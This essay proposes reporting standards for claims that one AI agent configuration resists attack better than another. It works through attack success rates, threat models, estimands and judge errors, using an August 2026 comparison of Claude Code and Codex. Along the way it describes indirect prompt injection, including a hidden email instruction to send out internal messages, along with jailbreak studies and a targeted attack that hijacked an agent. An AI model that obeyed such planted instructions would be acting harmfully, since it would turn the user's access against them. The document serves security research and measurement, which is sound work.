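# Reporting standards for claims that one AI agent configuration is more secure than another

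## How agent security is compared today

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. When a user gives it a task, such as fixing a bug or sorting an inbox, the agent works in a loop. It reads some material, chooses a step, uses a tool to carry it out (running a command, opening a web page, sending an email), then reads the result and chooses again. The agent needs some of the user's access to files, accounts and sometimes money. Anyone who can mislead the agent can misuse that access, so developers, security firms and government institutes have started to compare how well agents resist being misled.

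Comparisons of agent security usually put two attack success rates side by side. If the same attacks succeed 6% of the time against one product and never against its rival, the rival is judged more secure. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what exactly the testers attacked, which attacks they used, how many times they tried, and who decided that an attack had worked. Publishers vary widely in how much of this they disclose.

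### Configurations and attacks

A security test attacks an agent configuration, which consists of a particular version of a model, the software it runs in, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer writes and the model reads first), a level of reasoning effort (how long the model works through a problem before acting), and a set of tools, permissions and added safeguards. Changing one part can change the result completely. VentureBeat reported that, in test results Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

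A developer who reports hardening a configuration, which means changing it so that fewer attacks succeed, is comparing the configuration before and after the change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains an example. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks missed by Anthropic's classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each action the agent proposes. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again on a held-out attack set, which Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though these figures combine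 attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it had not.

Most comparisons of agents concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model, gives the example of an email that a user asks the agent to summarise. The email contains hidden instructions to send out all recent internal messages, and if the attack works, the model follows them as though they came from the user. The attacker does not need to know who the victim is, because text on a public web page can reach every agent that opens the page.

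Nobody has found a general defense against prompt injection. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) treats it as known that prevention is impossible in the general case, but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. (A reader of his blog objected that the impossibility is plausible for current models but unproven.) The test results so far fit Schneier's view. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public contest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, which is why success rates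 are worth comparing.

### Threat models and success rates

A rate is meaningful only for a particular kind of attacker. Security researchers describe that attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources it has. In several tests for the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic let the attacker optimise directly against the test scenarios and gave it many tries at each. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with each try. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different threat model. The attacker is GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, and it controls a single message in each test.

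The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a rule, a program, a model or a person. A scenario is one combination of an ordinary task and an attack, and an attempt is a single run of a scenario against one configuration. The rate can be calculated over attempts or over scenarios, and the results can differ widely. In one of the coding tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of the attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. A vendor could report either figure as the attack success rate.

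A third measure estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic used it to compare its models with other companies' on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with developers and with the British and American government institutes. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best of the other companies' models, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and reached the others through their public endpoints, which may have had extra safeguards.

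OpenAI's own figures for Sol differ again, with a perfect 1.000 on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 on stronger attacks against search and function-calling. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks had an average success rate of 3.77%, but cautions that such percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Security vendors also publish rankings, such as PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard of models under attack during long business tasks. No rule requires these publishers to use the same counting method or to state which one they used.

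### What a reporting standard is

A reporting standard is a list of facts that a published account of a test has to contain. A rule about how to test might require at least 50 attempts at every scenario, while a reporting standard would require the tester to state how many attempts there were. A tester who made only one attempt per scenario would break the testing rule but could meet the reporting standard by disclosing that number, and readers could then decide how much to discount the result. In medicine, reporting standards for clinical trials ask authors to explain how they assigned patients to treatments, while other rules govern how a trial may assign them. Reporting standards are appealing in a young field because people can agree on what to disclose long before they agree on the best method. However, describing a poor test fully does not make it a better test.

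### The August 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents that share a problem with permissions. By default, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that people who face many such requests stop paying close attention to them, and some turn them off. Anthropic later found that users approve 97% of the requests.

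Both companies responded by adding a mode in which software reviews the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action the agent proposes, and separate probes scan incoming material for hidden instructions. OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and a second agent approves or refuses its requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in the three categories used for the headline figure, and 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. Both products also have a mode without these checks, called bypassPermissions in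 Claude Code and Full Access in Codex.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, starting a week later. It published several tests in support. In one, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic commissioned another, a comparison with Codex, from a company called Trajectory Labs.

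Trajectory Labs tested each configuration on 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that it had held out from Anthropic, running each one 10 times for a total of 720 attempts. Outside a test, a successful attack would have led to something irreversible and harmful to the user, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

| Agent and model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
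| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | bypassPermissions | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Out of 720 attempts, 5.83% is 42 successes and 19.03% is 137. How strongly a result of zero successes supports a security claim is a separate statistical question.

Even with auto mode's safeguards off, the Claude models' 0.09% rate was far below Codex's rate with its reviewer on. Auto mode can therefore explain very little of the gap between the two products, since it had almost nothing left to stop. A browser test in the Opus 5 system card is better evidence that auto mode works, because the models without safeguards were weaker there. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% of the time with auto mode. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate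 fell from 29.7% to zero. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, but Anthropic built and ran the test itself.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's post makes clear who paid for the test and who ran it. A footnote lists the software tested as Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, which were among the latest public versions as of 17 July. Anthropic adds there that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the post, which could change the results. Codex v0.147.0 came out on 7 August, the day Anthropic published the post (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). By 22 September, both companies had released newer models (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*).

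Anthropic's Claude Code documentation ends its entry on Opus 5 with "Requires v2.1.219 or later", but the footnote gives an earlier version. The requirement may apply only to the model's fast mode, which the entry mentions just before. If it applies to the model as a whole, the Opus 5 runs must have used a setup that the footnote doesn't describe.

Both agents reached the web through the same thin layer of browser tools, which Trajectory Labs wrote. This removed one difference between the products, but it also removed any protection that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a real deployment might have. This matters for Codex because Anthropic notes higher attack success rates for OpenAI's models on browser tasks, where OpenAI's own extension might have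 made a difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max" reasoning effort, to show it at its highest level of reasoning, while the Claude models ran at "high". The higher setting may have helped Sol, but more reasoning does not reliably make a model harder to fool. Extended thinking cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in Anthropic's coding tests but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. Without a run of Sol at a lower setting, nobody can tell which side the difference helped.

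The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results, so every model in the table faced transferred attacks, meaning attacks developed against one system and then tried on another. Anthropic presents this as even-handed because the attacks were new to all the models. It could even put Claude at a disadvantage, if newer Claude models share weaknesses with an older one. But in the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, and the reverse did not hold. If Opus 4.7 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but less robust than its own successors, transferred attacks would produce roughly the pattern in the table, without showing how those successors fare against an attacker who works on them directly.

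### A second result

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for that year. The day after the announcement, he wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, and asked for more independent confirmation.

Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a different kind of test. Writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60 to 80% of a handful of runs. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

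That reply makes more sense if the two sides were counting different things, which they may have been. Willison (2026) first shared the finding as an attack on auto mode's protection against prompt injection, but added a correction on 30 August saying that a commenter had persuaded him it was not prompt injection in the classic sense. On that reading, Rehberger's successes would not have counted as successes in a test of prompt injection. The distinction may matter little to a user whose computer has run an attacker's code. Checking the attack against Trajectory Labs' scenarios would help settle whether the two sides were counting different things, but Rehberger noted that the commissioned evaluation did not seem to have even a published benchmark name.

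Both results can be accurate. Trajectory Labs measured how often 72 attacks developed against an older model worked on a newer one across a range of tasks. Rehberger measured how often one attack worked on the configuration he had built it for. Someone deciding whether to let Claude Code run unattended now has success rates of 0% and 80%, and averaging them would be meaningless. To use either result, that person would need to know more about the test behind it.

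## Defining what is being compared

Mismatches like the one between Trajectory Labs' result and Rehberger's are common in published research too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often give no sound basis for saying that one system is safer than another, and recommends defining the quantity being measured before comparing the numbers.

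### Estimates and estimands

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a tester wants to know, and an estimate is the number the test produces. An attack success rate is an estimate, and the corresponding estimand might be the probability that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal against a certain configuration. A vendor who calls one agent more secure than another makes a claim about estimands, since customers will face attacks that were not in the test.

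Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary drug trial. After three years, 40% of the patients on standard care are alive, against 65% of those on a new treatment. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. Saying that the treatment will help other patients is an inference, which needs a large enough sample. Calling the treatment superior also involves a judgement that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the difference might be statistically significant, but it would be worthless however many patients were in the trial, because the two numbers estimate different things.

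To pin down the estimand in a security test, they define a probabilistic threat model with three parts, written M = (s, D, C):

- The success criterion *s* is a rule that takes what the system did and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. It stands for the verdict of an ideal expert, which the judge in a real test only approximates.
- The goal distribution *D* states which goals attackers pursue and how often.
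- The conditions *C* cover the attacker's resources and information, including whether the attacker works on the target directly or transfers attacks from another system.

The definition was written for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model comply with harmful requests, but it also applies easily to agents. For an email assistant, *s* might be "the agent sends private data to an address the user never approved", and *D* might be the mix of thefts and frauds that criminals attempt by email. *C* might be a limit of ten messages, with the added condition that the attacker cannot see the agent's replies.

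A change in any of the three parts changes the estimand, even if the name of the measure stays the same. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, gives an example for the success criterion. Attacks in the WASP benchmark succeeded up to 85.7% of the time when its developers counted success at an intermediate stage, but 16.7% of the time when they counted only completed attacks. The survey also found two studies that report the same average rate, 84.30%, but measure different events in different populations. Of the 124 benchmarks and datasets in the survey's papers on threats, 93 appear in only one paper each.

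Vendors differ in the conditions they test. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection disclosures of four leading labs in spring 2026 and found no two alike. Anthropic reported on four settings in which an agent can be attacked, and OpenAI reported on one. Google had moved the subject to a separate safety framework, and Meta had published no such document for its closed model.

The goal distribution is the easiest part to forget. Anthropic does not say what population Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios sample. They might represent the attacks skilled testers think of, or the attacks a typical programmer will meet in a year. Most buyers want to know about the second, which is much harder to sample.

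### One attempt against many

The rule for counting success can change a rate more than any difference between products. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a scenario succeeds. If attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 9.6% chance and 100 attempts give 63%. With 392 attempts, the chance is 98%.

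In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested their new jailbreak method on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that Huang and colleagues had generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and selected the most promising one, but had generated only one response per request with the established method. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% under almost all settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose sharply under the settings that made responses more varied. Much of the new method's apparent advantage therefore came from the number of tries. They also sent a Llama 2 model plain harmful requests,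 without a jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

The number of attempts per attack also affects the success rate measured against agents. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. The average success rate over five malicious goals rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25.

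The formula applies to each scenario separately, and applying it to an average gives the wrong answer. If every one of CAISI's attacks had succeeded 57% of the time, success within 25 attempts would have been all but certain. The average after 25 attempts was 80%, so at least some of the attacks must have had a chance of about 6% or less per attempt. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5, the attacker would have breached about 27 of the 40 scenarios if the 0.56% chance per attempt had been the same in each. It breached 13, because the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Calculating the many-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate therefore requires results for each scenario.

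For the same reason, the ranking of two configurations can reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester runs 100 scenarios against each configuration. Each attempt against configuration A has a 2% chance of success in any scenario. Configuration B resists every attempt in 90 scenarios, but each attempt in the other ten has a 50% chance of success.

| Attempts per scenario | A: scenarios breached at least once | B: scenarios breached at least once |
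|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

If configuration A is more secure against one attack attempt and configuration B is more secure over 25, each vendor would report the number of attempts that favors its product, and both reports would be true. Which report a buyer needs depends on whether attackers can easily try again. They usually can by email, but often cannot when a system locks them out after the first failure.

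The August comparison does not report how successful attacks were distributed across scenarios. With ten attempts per scenario, the 42 successes against Codex in Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. An attacker with ten tries might therefore have breached between 7% and 58% of the scenarios. Reporting the number of successes for each of the 72 scenarios would show the actual percentage.

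With such a list, readers can calculate the rate for any number of attempts up to the number the tester made. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for agents, uses pass^k, the chance that an agent stays safe in all of *k* runs. If the agent stayed safe in *c* of *n* recorded runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* safe ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the attacker's chance of at least one success. An agent that was safe in nine of ten runs has an estimated pass^5 of one half, so an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in five attempts.

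Few authors make such a calculation possible. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the attack success rate are often ambiguous and that published code often leaves out the part that computes it. Unless the testers kept detailed logs, nobody can correct the mismatch afterwards.

### Specifying the configuration

A security claim also has to identify the two configurations it compares, in enough detail for another team to rebuild them. Naming the model is not enough. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same malicious instructions while adding the parts of a web agent one at a time. On its own, the model refused every instruction. It clearly refused 93.3% once the user's goal was in the system prompt, 73.3% once it could generate actions over several steps, and 53.3% once it also received a running record of events.

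The user's behaviour also matters, although it lies outside the product. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested 14 models on the same tasks with and without a simulated user participating. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time without the user and 41.1% with one. In phishing campaign tasks, the rate rose from 2.2% to 61.5%. They caution that several things changed at once, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. In reporting their results, they specify the model, the type of task, whether a user was present, and how randomly the simulated user behaved.

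*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes a fuller inventory, an "Agent Bill of Materials" modelled on the component lists that software suppliers give their customers. Its required fields include the model's name and version, the origin of the system prompt, and the name, version and permissions of every tool. It also requires a hash of the system prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes whenever the text does. Testers could use the hash to show that two runs used the same prompt without publishing the prompt, but a team that wants to rebuild the configuration needs the prompt itself. The proposal is not yet a standard, and it lacks a field for reasoning effort, which comparisons like the one in August would need.

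For the August comparison, Anthropic left out the system prompts, the exact model versions, any custom rules and the dates of the runs.

The dates matter because parts of a commercial agent run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change them without notice. The probe that scans incoming material for Claude Code's auto mode runs there, so "v2.1.205" identifies the version of the program on the user's computer but not the version of the probe. The name "auto mode" doesn't identify a fixed version either. In an October 2026 update to the post, Anthropic said that it had used the test findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, so a customer who turned the feature on that month got something different from what Trajectory Labs had tested. Chu notes that users of closed models cannot inspect the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and suggests that providers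 issue certificates tying a model's name to a fixed version. Users would still have to trust the provider. In the meantime, testers can date every attempt and repeat some of the first scenarios at the end, which may reveal a change made during testing.

There is more than one fair way to compare products whose settings differ. The tester can run both at their default settings, run both at their strongest settings, or match them on something measurable such as cost per task. These comparisons estimate different quantities. Choosing the same label for both products, such as "high" or "max", does not make their settings equivalent, because Anthropic and OpenAI each define their own scale.

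Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same procedure on both sides of a comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For instance, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French to measure the same thing. The shared browser tools in the August comparison are appropriate for comparing models, but someone choosing a product to install would need each agent tested with its own browser extension.

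### Stating the claim in one sentence

Medicine has a template for stating such claims. An international council of drug regulators and companies agreed on it in 2019, and the US regulator adopted it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2021). The guidance asks researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial, so that the question determines what data they collect. The pharmaceutical industry has widely adopted the framework, according to *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025). The framework has five components, which translate to agents as follows.

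| Component | In a drug trial | In the August comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | The new drug and the alternative | The two agent configurations |
| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | The scenarios that the 72 stand for |
| Endpoint | The outcome for each patient | Whether the attacker's goal was achieved in an attempt |
| Intercurrent events | Events after the start that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as stopping the drug | The agent abandons the task or hands control back to the user |
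| Summary measure | The figure that compares the groups | The difference between the shares of successful attempts |

A tester can run the same scenario against both agent configurations, which makes agents easier to study in this respect than patients. A patient can usually receive only one of the treatments at a time, so researchers have to infer what the other would have done.

The component that security reports most often lack is the intercurrent event. In auto mode, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic describes this rule but not how Trajectory Labs counted any attempts in which it applied. FDA guidance sets out several strategies for such events, and each would give a different result:

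- Ignore the event and record the outcome as it stands. An agent that stopped and asked was not hijacked, so the attack failed.
- Estimate what would have happened without the event, for example if the user had approved the action and the agent had carried on.
- Build the event into the outcome, so that an attempt counts in the agent's favour only if the agent resisted the attack *and* finished the task.
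- Restrict the question to scenarios in which the event would not occur under either configuration.

A tester using the last strategy might mistakenly discard every attempt in which the agent never opened the page containing the attack, reasoning that the attack had no chance to work. If one agent opens fewer pages than the other, the two rates then describe different sets of scenarios. The guidance warns trial statisticians against the same error with patients who drop out.

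With the first strategy, the August claim about Opus 5 could read: "In indirect prompt injection scenarios like the 72 tested, a single attempt using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 leads to irreversible harm less often against Claude Code v2.1.205 (Opus 5, high effort, auto mode) than against Codex v0.144.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort, Auto-review). Any attempt in which the agent stops early counts as a failed attack." This is clumsier than "no attack succeeded", but it makes clear that the claim does not cover attackers who work on Opus 5 directly or who try many times.

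Using the template requires some judgement. In December 2025, a working group on estimands was still asking the council for more guidance on which intercurrent events to include (EIWG, 2025). Agent testers will have similar arguments, but their readers will be able to see what they decided.

### Utility and false alarms

An agent that refuses every request will never be hijacked, so it gets a perfect security score under the usual definitions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), for example, counts a safe refusal as a failed attack. The paper therefore also reports two measures of utility, or how well the agent does its legitimate work. Benign utility is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share it completes when the material contains an injection. A safeguard that is too strict lowers benign utility, while one that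 removes attacks along with the information around them may lower only utility under attack.

A defense can greatly reduce an agent's benign utility. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo test in which a detector, a program that screens incoming material for injections, raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o's benign utility fell from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Detectors vary widely in how often they flag harmless material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 of them on attack-free tool outputs from ordinary agent work. Some raised no alarms, and one flagged more than 90% of the harmless outputs in one of the two test environments. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which blocked 69.1% of the tasks, because a task involves three or four outputs on average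 and a single alarm stops it. The chance of a false alarm grows with each output, just as a persistent attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt, so a report should give false alarm rates per task as well as per output.

Liu also shows why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Any detector can catch more attacks if its operator lowers the threshold for raising an alarm, so Liu set each one to flag 1% of harmless items. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The choice of harmless text also matters, because a low false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages, such as ProtectAI v2's 0.5%, may not hold for other text.

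Some safeguards make a model less useful without making it more secure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, including an added prompt that primes the model to refuse. The prompt blocked none of the harmful requests, but the model failed to answer 39 of 100 harmless ones with it and 8 without it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found defences that handled a harmless task normally when it came first in a prompt but rejected it when it came second. A utility test made up of simple, single requests would not detect this problem.

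Most researchers do not report these costs. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 86 papers on threats and found that 66 had an attack success rate or equivalent as their main result. Only 19 of those 66 also measured utility under the same attack. Papers on defences did slightly better, with 41 of 92 measuring both security and utility, and 18 of those also measuring delay and computing cost. Another 36 discussed cost only in words. *The Price of Safety* looked at defences for agents' memory and found that most papers report only the attack success rate, while a few add a single utility figure.

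The August post also gives no figure for how many of the ordinary tasks in the 72 scenarios either agent completed. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code), but people who choose to adopt a feature may differ from those who don't. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure would be the same if most of those blocks were mistakes.

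Filling this gap need not take much work. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, an open test for coding agents, mixes ten harmless samples with 35 that contain injections. Its report lists the number of false alarms (none) alongside the test's version, the agent's tools and the use of a defensive prompt. Ten samples are too few to rule out a modest false-alarm rate, but readers can see the sample size and discount the result accordingly.

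### Severity of harm

An attack success rate counts a stolen database and an unwanted email as one success each, so it can hide large differences in harm. For example, one of the five malicious goals in CAISI's experiment was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The other three were to run a malicious program, forward a login code, and send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day.

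The average success rate of 57% did not represent the individual goals well, since some succeeded far more often and others far less. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed and very harmful, since it can enable many other attacks. Large-scale data theft rarely succeeded, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, because the damage would be so great. Repeating each attack 25 times also changed the rates for individual goals considerably, so a goal that looks safe after one attempt may not be.

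Two configurations with the same average attack success rate can carry very different risks. For example, one might send harmless emails in 20% of attempts, while the other hands over login codes in 20%. A vendor could also lower its average by adding harmless attack goals that its agent resists.

Reporting a separate rate for each goal prevents this, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a higher rate for one kind of harm may only mean that the testers wrote easier attacks for it, like giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. This problem arises when ranking the goals against each other, so comparing two configurations on the same goal avoids it.

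Trajectory Labs counted only serious harms, so its successes are more alike than CAISI's. Anthropic divided the results by whether the agent worked through text or browser screenshots, but not by goal, so a reader cannot tell whether the 42 successes against Codex were mostly frauds or mostly thefts.

Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic shows how severity can be reported. It had a model grade real coding sessions from 0, for a reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. At level 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level tested. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use. Reporting results by severity still lets readers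 choose whether to consider only disasters or include smaller accidents.

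## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every attack success rate depends on the rule used to judge success, and two reasonable rules can give very different rates for the same runs. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The first counted a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, and gave a rate of 21.7%. The second also checked how the agent used the tool, such as which address it emailed, and gave 1.2%. The first rule counted an agent as hijacked even if it ignored the attack and used the same tool for the user's own task.

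### Kinds of judge

The most direct way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check the state of the environment after the run. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested web agents and counted one kind of theft as successful only if the user's real login details appeared in a log on the attacker's server. This kind of check rarely counts a failed attack as a success, but it detects only outcomes the tester thought to look for. A check for an exact match would miss a leak of the username without the password, so Malla and Siby recorded partial leaks as a separate outcome.

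Other judges apply a fixed rule to the record of the run, such as searching it for a forbidden action or phrase. Rules take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same record, but a crude rule can't distinguish an agent that obeys an instruction from one that quotes it in a warning to the user.

A language model can read the whole record and recognise harm that no rule anticipated. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a rule and a language model to the same 14,560 runs. The rule classified 5.6% of runs as complete successes and the model 5.3%, but the rule classified 2.0% as partial compliance and the model 7.3%. Despite the similar totals for complete success, the success rate for one attack method was 13.6% under the rule and about 9% under the model.

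Language models also differ greatly from one another as judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human readers on 596 responses to harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the responses that the readers counted as successes, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. A single model's decisions may also change with the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, asked seven models whether to allow 98 proposed agent actions, then presented the same evidence in a different order. Six of the seven changed their decision on at least 17% of the actions.

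Human judgments are the standard for checking the other judges, but people are too slow to read thousands of runs, and they also need a written success criterion.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If attacks really succeed in a share α of attempts, the judge correctly counts TPR × α of all attempts as successes and wrongly adds FPR × (1 − α). On average, then,

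measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When attacks seldom succeed, false positives can far outnumber the real successes a judge detects. Shaw's first rule detected all three real successes but also counted 53 of the 255 failures as successes, a false positive rate (FPR) of 21%, so 53 of the 56 successes it reported were false. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the FPR of each judge it tests for this reason.

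Missed successes make an agent look safer than it is. If attackers hijack an agent in 36 of 720 attempts and the judge catches only 6% of real successes, as the weakest model above did, the report would show about two successes, and quite possibly none.

Using the same judge for both products does not cancel these errors, because the judge may find one product's behaviour harder to read. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. One system nevertheless appears to have a success rate of 46% and the other 60%. Only one pair of error rates for each system fits those figures:

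| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46% | 0.90 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 60% |

In a large enough test, this difference would be statistically significant even though the systems are equally secure. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

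Judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models and defences. Language models may also favour their own output, which matters when a vendor's model judges the vendor's product against a rival. When Li, Wang and colleagues tested their defence in *PACE* (2026), they never used a model from the family under attack as the only judge.

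### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example above, the formula gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B, so the false difference disappears.

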